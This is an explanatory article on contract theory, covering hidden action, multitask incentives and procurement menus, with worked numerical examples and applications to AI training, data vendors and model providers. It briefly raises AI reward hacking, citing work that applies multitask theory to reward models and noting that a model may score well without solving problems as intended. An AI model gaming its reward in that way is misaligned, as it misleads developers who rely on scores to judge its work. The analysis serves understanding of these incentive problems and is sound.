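# Incentive distortions when AI developers observe outputs but not the effort behind them

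## What is hidden when a buyer sees only the output?

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how payment terms affect what people do for one another when one side knows less than the other. One of its central problems is that a buyer can see what a supplier delivers but not the effort, cost or method behind it. The supplier bears the cost of careful work while the buyer gets most of the benefit, so a supplier whose pay does not depend on care has reason to take less of it. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. Buyers usually respond by tying pay to the output. This helps, but it also changes what suppliers find worth delivering, and it can be so expensive that a buyer is better off accepting poor work.

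Economists first studied the problem in insurance, employment and sharecropping. It now arises in AI too. Developers train models by rewarding their answers, buy training data from outside vendors, hire contractors to adapt models, and sell access to customers who see only the text and the invoice.

The buyer is whoever pays for or rewards an output, and the supplier is whoever or whatever produces it. Textbooks call them the principal and the agent, but "agent" could be confused with "AI agent", which means software that acts on somebody's behalf.

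### The basic model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard model as a game in which the buyer moves first by announcing a payment rule, which the supplier accepts or declines. If the supplier accepts, it chooses a level of effort, which is costly to it and hidden from the buyer. The output depends on both effort and luck, and the buyer pays what the rule prescribes for that output. Because the buyer cannot check effort, only the output is contractible, meaning that the parties can measure it well enough to base payment on it.

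A buyer who sees only the output can't reliably tell how much effort went into it, because luck also affects the result. If careful work always succeeded and careless work always failed, the output would reveal the effort, and the buyer could refuse to pay for failures. But when a brand pays a social media influencer for a sponsored post, it can count the views, and a lazy post sometimes does well while a careful one does badly.

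Effort level $i$ costs the supplier $c_i$, earns it expected pay of $T_i$, and gives the buyer an expected value of $R_i$. The supplier's expected payoff is $T_i - c_i$ and the buyer's is $R_i - T_i$. These add up to $R_i - c_i$, which doesn't include the payment. Pay therefore divides the joint value between the two sides and changes its size only through the supplier's choice of effort. The first-best is the outcome with the largest $R_i - c_i$, which the parties would reach if the buyer could see effort and pay for it directly. The distortion is the difference between the first-best and what the supplier delivers under a given payment rule.

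To get a particular level of effort $i$, the buyer must satisfy two conditions. The participation condition is that the supplier's expected payment minus its cost is at least what it would get by walking away, which the model usually sets at zero: $T_i - c_i \geq 0$. The incentive condition is that the supplier does at least as well at that level as at any other level $k$ it could choose unseen: $T_i - c_i \geq T_k - c_k$. When the supplier is indifferent, the model assumes it does what the buyer prefers, since a trivially larger payment would break the tie. The model also assumes limited liability, meaning the buyer may pay the supplier nothing but cannot fine it. The supplier's rent is whatever it earns above its cost because the buyer cannot see effort.

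### A worked example

Suppose high effort costs the supplier 2 and succeeds with probability 0.8, while low effort costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.4. Success is worth 8 to the buyer and failure is worth nothing. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proves that when there are only two outcomes, an optimal contract pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure, so the buyer only has to choose the size of the bonus, $b$.

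A bonus of 2.5 covers the cost of high effort on average, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. It satisfies the participation condition and still fails, since a supplier that slacks succeeds four times in ten anyway and collects an expected 1 for doing nothing. High effort is worth the supplier's while only when

$$0.8b - 2 \geq 0.4b, \quad \text{that is, when } b \geq 5.$$

At a bonus of 5, the buyer expects to pay 4 for work that costs 2, and the supplier's rent is 2. The buyer can also offer no bonus and accept the output that low effort produces.

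| | High effort, bonus of 5 | Low effort, no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected value of the output | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Supplier's cost | 2 | 0 |
| Joint value | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Expected pay | 4 | 0 |
| Supplier's rent | 2 | 0 |
| What the buyer keeps | 2.4 | 3.2 |

High effort is efficient because it yields a joint surplus of 4.4, against 3.2 for low effort. But the buyer keeps only 2.4 if it induces high effort and 3.2 if it accepts low effort, so it accepts low effort and the two sides together lose 1.2. The buyer knows exactly how much effort it will get and prefers that to paying the rent, so the loss occurs without anyone cheating or making a mistake.

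In this example, high effort is worth its cost whenever success is worth more than 5, but the buyer will pay for it only once success is worth 10. When success is worth between 5 and 10, high effort would be worthwhile but doesn't happen. The rent equals the cost of high effort divided by $L - 1$, where $L$ is how many times likelier the bonus-earning result is under high effort than under low effort (here 0.8/0.4 = 2). The rent therefore rises as low effort becomes more likely to succeed. If low effort never succeeded, a bonus of 2.5 would be enough and the rent would be zero. If low effort succeeded six times in ten, the bonus would have to be 10 and the rent would be 6.

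### Why the buyer cannot simply charge a fee

Without limited liability, the problem disappears. The buyer could sell the supplier the right to the whole 8 for an upfront fee of 4.4. High effort would leave the supplier with zero (6.4 − 2 − 4.4) and low effort with a loss of 1.2, so the supplier would work hard and the buyer would keep the entire joint value. Economists call this selling the project to the agent, and the same logic explains Harris and Raviv's (1979) finding that monitoring brings no gain when the supplier is indifferent to risk. In their longer survey, Dütting and colleagues treat the solution as trivial and unrealistic because it ignores that the buyer usually has more money. A freelance web designer, for example, can't normally buy out a client's future revenue before building the site.

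Suppliers who dislike risk create a similar difficulty even when fines are possible. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses this case. Its example is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. The repairman dislikes risk and the owner does not mind it, so a flat wage would be best if the owner could see the effort. Because the owner cannot, pay has to rise with running time, which exposes the repairman to risk he would pay to avoid. In Holmstrom's numerical version, the best available contract gets half the effort that would be best if the owner could see it, and a weighted measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

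In both versions, a buyer who has set the right terms knows that the supplier worked hard, because the terms made hard work worthwhile. The buyer still withholds the bonus after a failure, even though both sides know the failure was bad luck, because paying it anyway would remove the supplier's reason to work.

With more than two possible outputs, paying more can lead the supplier to work less. In Dütting and colleagues' running example, three levels of effort cost 0, 1 and 2, and the output can be worth 0, 1 or 7. No effort always yields the worthless output. Medium effort yields the 1 or the 7 with equal probability, and high effort yields the 7 five times in six and the 1 otherwise. If the buyer pays 3 for the best output and nothing for the others, the supplier chooses high effort and the buyer keeps 3.5. If the buyer adds a payment of 1 for the middling output, which looks like a fair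 reward for partial success, the supplier drops to medium effort and the buyer keeps 2. The middling output is three times as likely under medium effort as under high effort, so paying for it in effect rewards working less. A buyer has to know the probabilities and costs to see this, and Dütting and colleagues warn that the optimal rule is sensitive to small errors in them.

### When another signal helps

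A buyer who cannot see effort may still see something besides the output, such as a time log, a test report or a record of complaints. Holmstrom's main result is that such a signal belongs in the contract if it would help someone who already knew the output to guess the effort. Otherwise, it has no value in the contract. Economists call this the informativeness principle, and it is reputed to be the most robust result in the literature on moral hazard, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

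Suppose the repairman's machine can also break down because of a component he doesn't control. An owner who can find out which component failed should pay him more for the same running time when it was that component than when it was a part in his care.

A rough signal of effort can also make a large difference in the worked example. Suppose the buyer runs a check after delivery that comes back clean nine times in ten after high effort and three times in ten after low effort, whether or not the project succeeded. If the buyer pays the bonus only for a success with a clean check, high effort earns it with probability 0.72 and low effort with probability 0.12. The smallest bonus that induces high effort falls from 5 to about 3.33, expected pay from 4 to 2.4, and the rent from 2 to 0.4. The buyer now keeps 4.0 by inducing high effort, against 3.2 by settling for low effort, so the buyer chooses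 high effort, which is the efficient outcome, provided the check costs less than 0.8. A check that came back clean nine times in ten regardless of effort would not help. The buyer would have to raise the bonus to about 5.56 to make up for the times it went unpaid, and expected pay would still be 4.

That proviso about cost matters because Holmstrom assumed that signals are free. He showed that an informative signal has some value, but stated explicitly that his result does not establish how much. He pointed to two ways of saving money on signals, which were to check only when the output is bad or to check at random. Under limited liability, the first can fail. In the worked example, running the same check only on failures is worth nothing, because a failure with a clean report has the same probability (0.18) under high effort as under low. The buyer has no reason to pay for that combination,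 and it already pays the minimum after other failures. Holmstrom's repairman dislikes risk, so he benefits from a more accurate assessment of his failures in a way that a supplier who cares only about average pay does not.

Later work has added other qualifications. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) shows that, with limited liability, the gains from a more precise signal fall towards zero as the incentive problem becomes weaker. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since if high effort cost 0.2 instead of 2, the rent would be only 0.2, and no signal could save the buyer more than that. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) studied a supplier who has to be induced both to work and to report honestly that the work is ready, and found that informativeness alone no longer decides whether a signal belongs in the contract. Price lists are usually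 simple contracts, and Holmstrom himself noted that a buyer restricted to such contracts, for instance a price that is linear in quantity, may be unable to use an informative signal at all.

### Effort, type and route

Effort is only one thing a buyer may fail to see. Following the economist Bernard Salanié, Dütting and colleagues separate private information about what the supplier does from private information about who the supplier is. With the second kind, called hidden information, the supplier knows its own costs or ability before the parties agree on terms, but the buyer does not. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection.

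Suppose some suppliers in the worked example can exert high effort at a cost of 1 instead of 2, but the buyer cannot tell which ones. A bonus of 2.5 is enough to get high effort from these suppliers, and the buyer would keep 4.4. But if the buyer offers 2.5 to everyone, the higher-cost suppliers exert low effort and still receive an expected 1. If it offers 5 to everyone, the lower-cost suppliers earn a rent of 3.

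Hidden information and hidden action also have different remedies, which *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) compares. A buyer can reduce hidden information by screening, which means running tests before it commits, or the supplier can signal its quality, as a job applicant does with a degree. A buyer can address hidden action by monitoring the work or tying pay to results. Even thorough screening doesn't protect the buyer against what the supplier chooses to do after signing.

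A third thing a buyer may not see is the route, meaning the method, model, data or computation the supplier uses to produce the output. Formally, the route is a hidden action, because the supplier chooses it after the terms are set and the buyer cannot observe the choice. It needs a separate name because "effort" suggests only how hard the supplier works. A supplier can take a different route while working just as hard, or use a much cheaper route to deliver something that looks the same.

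The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed, in a result that Dütting and colleagues restate, that no payment rule based on outputs can induce an action if some cheaper action, or cheaper mixture of actions, produces the same outputs with the same probabilities. Both options earn the same expected pay under any such rule, so the supplier keeps more by taking the cheaper one. For example, suppose two actions each succeed with probability 0.8, but one costs 2 and the other costs 0.5. If the supplier is paid a bonus $b$ for success, it expects to keep $0.8b - 2$ from the first and $0.8b - 0.5$ from the second, so it prefers the second however large the bonus is.

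If two ways of producing an output are identical in everything the buyer values, the supplier is right to choose the cheaper one. The buyer loses when it cares about something its measure of the output doesn't capture, such as whether the answer will hold up in unusual cases or whether the supplier had the right to use the data. Paying more for the measured output doesn't help in that case, because the buyer needs a signal that differs between the two ways of producing it.

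### Four relations in AI

Four relations in the AI industry have this structure.

- A developer training a model is the buyer and the model is the supplier (leaving aside whether a model has effort at all); the developer sees and scores the model's answers, but does not directly see whether the computation behind them solved the problem in the intended way.
- A developer buying data sees the examples and labels that a vendor delivers, but not how much care the vendor's workers took or whether a person produced them at all.
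- A developer hiring a contractor for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, sees the adapted model and its scores on agreed tests, but not the data and shortcuts that went into it.
- A customer of a model provider sees the text and the bill, but not which model wrote the text or how much computation the provider spent on it.

The same company can be the buyer in the first three of these and the supplier in the last. Most of the outputs also have several qualities, and the buyer measures only some of them.

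Work applying these ideas to language models is recent, and much of it is conceptual. Kaltenpoth and Müller, for example, analyse organisations that adopt a language model by sorting the existing literature into hidden characteristics and hidden actions, but they do not measure how large either problem is. They also treat the model itself as the supplier, whereas a customer who pays for access is also dealing with a company that has its own costs and makes its own choices. That company may swap one model for another even if neither model's behaviour changes.

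Dütting and colleagues observe that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Neither rule resembles the bonus for success in the worked example. A subscription is a flat payment, so on its own it gives the supplier no reason to bear costs the customer cannot see, although the prospect of losing the customer next month may. Under per-token pricing, the payment depends on the amount of text. For a marketing campaign, Dütting and colleagues describe the alternative of paying according to profit or audience engagement, which works only if the customer can measure these and both sides accept the figures.

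## Why does pay for measured work reduce unmeasured work?

The supplier in the earlier worked example had only one kind of work to do, but most jobs have several parts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when pay depends only on the parts a buyer can measure.

One example is a dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected test-based pay to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardised tests hardly cover. In a model where teachers have a single task, the supporters are almost automatically right, because extra effort on the test doesn't have to reduce effort on anything else. If the model includes a second task, the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic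 skills perfectly.

### Two tasks, one of them paid

Suppose a supplier puts $t_1$ units of effort into one task and $t_2$ into another. The buyer can measure the first task and pays a rate of $a$ per unit for it. The buyer can't measure the second. The supplier's cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(t_1^2 + t_2^2 + 2g\,t_1t_2\right), \quad g = 0.5.$$

The squared terms make each extra unit of a task cost more than the one before. When $g$ is positive, the last term means that doing more of one task also raises the cost of an extra unit of the other, as it would for someone who is tired or short of time. The supplier also gets a private benefit worth 1 per unit of each task, such as pride in the work, so it does some of both even on a flat wage.

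The supplier adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. That gives two conditions, $t_1 + 0.5t_2 = 1 + a$ and $t_2 + 0.5t_1 = 1$, and solving them gives

$$t_1 = \frac{2 + 4a}{3}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{2 - 2a}{3}.$$

Raising $a$ therefore lowers effort on the second task, because the extra work on the first task makes the second harder while its reward stays the same. Suppose also that the buyer's value is $t_1 \times t_2$, so that either task is worthless without the other.

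| Pay rate for task 1 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Value to the buyer, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A low rate of pay for the measured task helps, but the gain disappears at a rate of 0.5, and at a rate of 1 the supplier produces nothing of value. A buyer who looked only at the measured task would see output triple.

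If the buyer could measure both tasks and paid 2 per unit for each, the supplier would put 2 units of effort into each and the value would be 4, which is the first-best outcome. Paying 1 per unit for the first task alone also gets 2 units of effort on that task, but the result is worthless.

### How strong should the pay be?

The full model adds noise and risk. The buyer sees $x_1 = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma_1^2$, and pays $a x_1$ plus a fixed amount. The supplier dislikes risk, so it values uncertain pay at its average minus $\tfrac{1}{2}ra^2\sigma_1^2$, where $r$ is the strength of the dislike. The joint value of the arrangement is

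$$B(t_1,t_2) - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}ra^2\sigma_1^2.$$

$B$ is the buyer's expected benefit, and $C$ is now the supplier's cost minus any satisfaction it gets from the work. The fixed amount drops out, as pay did in the basic model.

Linear pay, which rewards each unit of output equally, removes the incentive to shift output from one period to another. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the contrasting example of a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached it, or can no longer do so, she gains by pushing sales into the next month. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that linear pay is optimal under certain assumptions when the supplier adjusts its effort continuously and can see its results as they accumulate.

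With only one task, the best rate is

$$a = \frac{B'}{1 + r\sigma^2C''},$$

where $B'$ is the value of one more unit of effort and $C''$ is how fast the cost of an extra unit climbs. The rate is lower when the measure is noisier or the supplier dislikes risk more. It is also lower when $C''$ is large, because the supplier then responds less to pay.

Adding a second, unmeasured task changes the calculation. One more unit on task 1 brings the buyer $B_1$ and costs the supplier $a$, since the supplier works until its marginal cost equals its pay. But the supplier also cuts task 2 by $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units, and each of those was worth $B_2$ to the buyer. The supplier saves nothing by the cut, because the last unit of task 2 cost it nothing on balance. Setting the net gain against the extra risk gives

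$$a = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the buyer's gains from one more unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast the cost of an extra unit of each task rises as the supplier does more of that task. $C_{12}$ is how much one more unit of either task adds to the cost of an extra unit of the other. The numerator is the buyer's gain from task 1 minus its loss on task 2, and the denominator reduces the rate to allow for risk.

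In the two-task example, $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, so two extra units of the first task displace one unit of the second. Without risk, the formula gives a rate of 1/7, or about 0.14. This is below the 0.25 that maximizes the buyer's value before pay, because the formula also includes the supplier's costs. With $r\sigma_1^2 = 1$, the rate drops only to about 0.11. Pay is weak here mostly because of the second task, so measuring the first more accurately would barely raise the rate.

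The formula gives a negative rate when the damage to task 2 outweighs the gain on task 1. A buyer would then want to charge the supplier for measured work. But suppliers can often make their measured output look worse without effort, so in practice the lowest sensible rate is zero, and a buyer can end up paying nothing extra even for useful work that it can measure perfectly.

A buyer with even a poor measure of the second task can get more of that task by paying for the poor measure or by paying less for the good measure of the first. Holmström describes a seller who brings in sales, which are easy to count, and also affects the firm's reputation, which the firm can judge only from patchy customer feedback. If the two tasks compete for the same hours and reputation is essential, the firm has to pay the same rate for effort on both, and that rate has to be low because the feedback is so noisy.

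### When a flat wage is best

If $g$ is 1 instead of 0.5, the supplier's cost depends only on its total effort, so each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other. On a flat wage, the supplier is willing to do 1 unit in total and doesn't mind how it is split. The buyer can ask for half a unit of each task and get a value of 0.25. Paying any positive rate for task 1 moves all the effort to that task and reduces the value to zero.

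Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this, using a home-remodelling contractor as an example. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured qualities, and all the tasks draw on the same attention, the best linear contract pays a flat amount. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

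"Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" uses the result to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality, and rewarding speed is less likely to reduce it. The paper also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would undermine a deadline clause.

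The argument for a flat wage depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people enjoy working up to a point, so they do some work even on a flat wage. A supplier without this private motive would do nothing on a flat wage, so paying for the measured task would divert no effort from the unmeasured one.

### A measure can track value and still misdirect effort

A measure can be bad for reasons other than noise. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on something other than what the buyer wants generally falls short of the first-best, even when the supplier doesn't mind risk. How far short depends on whether effort that raises the measure also raises true value, and by how much.

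A measure can be closely correlated with value even when the effort that raises the measure doesn't raise value. Suppose a bank branch's profits and its number of accounts both rise and fall with the local economy, so that accounts predict profits very well across branches and years. If the easiest way for a manager to add accounts is to open ones that nobody uses, paying per account adds accounts but no profit. The correlation came from the economy, which the manager doesn't control. A measure that is only loosely correlated with profit can work better if the manager's effort moves both in the same direction.

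Holmström illustrates the problem with a measure equal to $t_1 + t_2$, where $t_1$ is the only effort the buyer values and $t_2$ is manipulation. Suppose each task costs the supplier half the square of the effort put into it, and the supplier has no motive besides pay. At a pay rate of 1, the supplier puts 1 unit of effort into each task. The total cost is 1 and the buyer gets a value of 1, so the joint value is zero. The best rate is 0.5, which gives a joint value of 0.25, half of what would be possible without manipulation.

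More generally, let the value be $p_1t_1 + p_2t_2$ and the measure $m_1t_1 + m_2t_2$. With the same costs, the best rate achieves this share of the first-best joint value:

$$\frac{(p_1m_1 + p_2m_2)^2}{(p_1^2 + p_2^2)(m_1^2 + m_2^2)}.$$

The share is 1 when the measure weights the tasks in the same proportions as the buyer does, and 0 when the measure responds only to work the buyer doesn't value. The expression doesn't include noise or risk, so measuring the same thing more accurately wouldn't raise the share.

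Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an early version of Baker's model, in which the supplier misdirects effort across situations instead of tasks. The supplier can see which situation it is in and the buyer can't, so the supplier works hardest in situations where effort raises the measure most. The mathematics is the same as for multiple tasks, because effort in each situation can be treated as a separate task.

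The bank branch resembles Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily and rewarded them for selling existing customers more products. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. According to figures Holmström cites, these accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, while it paid $185 million in penalties and lost thousands of employees, its chief executive and much of its reputation. He also cites the public schools of Atlanta, where an investigation concluded that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. These cases show that manipulation can be widespread within an organisation, but they are well known because they went so badly, so they don't show how often it happens under measured pay. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*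 (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the 1991 model to the reward models that score an AI system's answers in training.

### When the distortion is smaller

If practising basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, $C_{12}$ is negative, and paying for the first produces more of both. With $g = -0.5$ in the two-task example, raising the rate from 0 to 1 raises effort on the paid task from 2 to 3.33 and on the unpaid task from 2 to 2.67. This happens only if more work on one task makes the other less costly for the supplier. It isn't enough that the buyer needs both tasks together, as the buyer did in the original example, where the supplier still neglected one.

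A supplier that cares more about the work can also be given stronger incentive pay without abandoning the unmeasured work. If the private motive in the original example is 2 per unit instead of 1, a rate of 1 still reduces effort on the second task by 0.67, but 0.67 remains. In the extreme case where the supplier wants exactly what the buyer wants, a flat wage achieves the first-best.

A buyer can also split the job between suppliers. Suppose one supplier does only task 1, paid at a rate of 1, and another does only task 2 on a flat wage. Their efforts are 2 and 1, and the value is 2, whereas a single supplier paid at the same rate produced nothing of value. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a buyer with two identical workers should make only one responsible for each task, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to the other. The worker with the easily measured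 tasks gets stronger incentives and the heavier workload. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely a buyer can divide work, since a factory, for example, can't have one worker make an item quickly and another make the same item carefully.

Ownership can have a similar effect. Fast-food franchisees pay the chain royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the franchisee can safely have strong incentives to sell because the franchisee also loses if the business runs down. A manager with the same incentives might neglect the restaurant's long-term value. A contractor who keeps every dollar saved may instead be tempted to skimp on quality.

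When employers can't tie pay closely to performance, they can restrict what people do at work. An office may ban personal phone calls for clerks on a fixed salary but allow them for salespeople on commission, who already lose money when they chat.

### What happened in workplaces

Testing the theory is hard because a researcher has to measure something that the employer can't. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this at five manufacturers in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The factories inspected quality only lightly and didn't identify who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded its maker. Workers could earn an output bonus worth roughly 40% of their base pay in some periods, but not in the control periods.

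| Workers' usual pay | Change in hourly output with the bonus | Change in defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |

Workers on hourly wages made many more items, but their defect rate nearly doubled. Those already on piece rates hardly changed. The journal version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), likewise reports a statistically significant trade-off between quantity and quality only for the hourly workers.

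The theory can explain the difference, since piece-rate workers would have shifted their effort towards quantity long before the study began. A small response to a new bonus therefore doesn't mean the existing pay was harmless. But the factories, not the researchers, had chosen each worker's type of base pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also didn't test whether the bonus was profitable, and a doubled defect rate may matter little if defects are rare and cheap to fix.

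Most earlier studies found less diversion or none. Hossain and List (2012) ran a similar bonus experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could see, and found no sign that workers gave up quality for quantity. Experiments with teachers in Kenya and India found that bonuses improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones.

Hong and colleagues suspect that many of these studies found little effect because the workers knew their employer could see the unrewarded work. A worker who expects to stay has reason to protect quality that the boss can see, even if no bonus depends on it. An experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) with referees at an economics journal fits this explanation. Referees who were paid to meet a deadline replied faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. Their reports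 to the papers' authors, who didn't know their identities, became slightly shorter.

The explanation is less certain for the teachers. Bonuses may have done no harm there because the employer could see the unrewarded work, but teaching one skill may also have helped with another, or the teachers may have cared about their pupils regardless of pay.

Employers can also make workers pay for poor work when it is discovered. In a study by Edward Lazear (2000), windshield installers were paid per installation but had to replace defective ones at their own expense.

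## What happens in procurement when the supplier chooses how to deliver?

A buyer can often see what a job produced and, from the supplier's invoices or accounts, what it cost. But the buyer still can't tell how hard the supplier tried to keep the cost down. A tunnel may have cost little because the rock was soft or because the builder organised the work well. Economists developed the theory of this problem for governments that buy from private firms or regulate monopolies such as water and electricity companies, but it applies to any buyer who lets the supplier decide how to deliver.

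### Paying a fixed price or paying the cost

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, built the standard model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), published when Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, sets out a simple version. The supplier's realised cost is

$$C = \beta - e,$$

where $\beta$ is what the job would cost this supplier without any special effort, and $e$ is the effort it puts into saving money. The supplier knows its own $\beta$ before it signs and chooses $e$ afterwards. The buyer sees only $C$, so the model combines hidden information with hidden action.

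Effort costs the supplier $\psi(e)$, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. Since a unit of effort saves 1, effort is efficient when the last unit also costs 1, or $\psi'(e) = 1$.

Suppose $\beta$ is either 3 or 3.4 with equal probability, and effort costs $e^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1, which costs 0.5, so the full cost of the job is 2.5 for the low-cost supplier and 2.9 for the high-cost one. A buyer who could see both $\beta$ and effort would pay 2.7 on average.

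Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it chooses the efficient effort. But if the buyer needs the job done whichever supplier it faces, it has to offer 2.9. The low-cost supplier accepts the same price and earns a rent of 0.4.

Under cost reimbursement, the buyer pays whatever the job costs. The supplier gains nothing by saving money, so it makes no effort, and the buyer pays 3 or 3.4. No one earns a rent, but the average payment rises to 3.2. Billing a language model's customers by the token resembles cost reimbursement in that the charge rises with the computation used.

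### A menu of contracts

The buyer can do better than either by letting the supplier choose between two contracts, one that pays a fixed price of 2.74 and one that pays 1.86 plus 40% of the realised cost.

A high-cost supplier would lose money at the fixed price of 2.74, so it takes the second contract. Because it keeps only 60 cents of each dollar it saves, it stops at an effort of 0.6. Its realised cost is 2.8 and it receives 2.98, which just covers that cost and its effort. A low-cost supplier would earn a rent of 0.24 under either contract, so it is willing to take the fixed price, under which it exerts the efficient effort.

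| | Fixed price | Cost reimbursement | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of the low-cost supplier | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effort of the high-cost supplier | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rent of the low-cost supplier | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average payment | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.86 |

The buyer deliberately accepts too little effort from the high-cost supplier. To get more effort, it would have to make that supplier's contract more attractive to low-cost suppliers, and then pay every low-cost supplier more not to pose as a high-cost one.

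Laffont and Tirole's full model has a continuous range of suppliers. Each announces the cost it expects, and the announcement determines the lump sum the buyer pays and the buyer's share of any overrun. The most efficient supplier gets a fixed price, and the others get partial reimbursement. Every supplier except the least efficient earns a rent. The Academy concludes that higher costs than necessary aren't always a sign of bad regulation, since they can be part of the best available arrangement.

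For a supplier with innate cost $\beta$, the effort that the buyer should aim for satisfies

$$\psi'(e) = 1 - k\,\frac{F(\beta)}{f(\beta)}\,\psi''(e).$$

The left side is the supplier's cost for the last unit of effort, and the 1 is the amount that unit saves. The rest is the rent the buyer avoids paying by asking for less effort.

- $F(\beta)$ is the share of suppliers more efficient than this one, all of whom earn more if this supplier's incentives get stronger.
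- $f(\beta)$ measures how common suppliers with this particular cost are. If they are rare, the buyer gives up little by letting them slack.
- $\psi''(e)$ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort climbs, like $C''$ in the earlier formula for the best pay rate. When it is large, stronger incentives bring little extra effort but still raise the rents of the more efficient suppliers.
- $k$ is how much the buyer minds paying rent. It is 1 for a buyer who cares only about its own bill. For a government it is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the harm that taxation does to the economy per dollar raised.

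For the most efficient supplier, $F(\beta)$ is zero, so effort is efficient. A supplier that keeps a share $1-b$ of its savings works until $\psi'(e) = 1-b$, so the buyer should reimburse a share of costs equal to the last term in the formula, which is 0.4 in the example.

If three-quarters of suppliers had low costs instead of half, avoiding paying them rent would matter more. The buyer would do best to offer a choice between a fixed price of 2.5 and full reimbursement, and the rarer high-cost suppliers would make no effort.

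### How much the buyer has to know

To calculate the best menu, a buyer needs to know how costs vary across suppliers and how effort affects those costs. Few buyers know this, but a simpler menu often does nearly as well. The Academy cites Rogerson (2003), who showed that a choice between a single fixed price and full reimbursement captures at least three quarters of the surplus from the best menu when effort costs are quadratic and all cost levels in the range are equally likely. Garrett (2014) shows in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* that the same choice minimises the buyer's highest possible expected payment when the buyer doesn't know how suppliers feel about effort.

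Later work drops other assumptions about the buyer's knowledge. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) shows that a buyer who knows nothing about costs can guarantee itself a definite fraction of the first-best by paying a fixed share of the value it receives. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) study a buyer who has a cost estimate but must also guard against errors in it.

### When cutting cost also cuts quality

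Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, considered cost savings that do harm, unlike those discussed so far. For example, a private company running a prison can save money by hiring fewer or less qualified guards. The government would notice the decline in quality, but it couldn't prove it in court, and it couldn't have listed every possible way to save money in the contract.

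Suppose again that a unit of effort saves 1 and costs the supplier $e^2/2$ in total, but now each unit also lowers quality by an amount worth 0.8 to the buyer. The joint gain is

$$e - 0.8e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 = 0.2e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2.$$

The efficient effort is 0.2, which yields a joint gain of 0.02. A supplier on a fixed price ignores the loss of quality and chooses an effort of 1. It gains 0.5 and the buyer loses 0.8, a joint loss of 0.3. Under cost reimbursement the supplier makes no effort, and the joint gain is zero. The stronger incentive is therefore worse here. Even a buyer who foresaw this and negotiated the price down by 0.5 would be 0.3 worse off than if the supplier had made no effort.

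The comparison depends on how much quality each unit of saving destroys.

| Quality lost per unit of effort | Efficient effort | Joint gain at efficient effort | Joint gain under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.3 |

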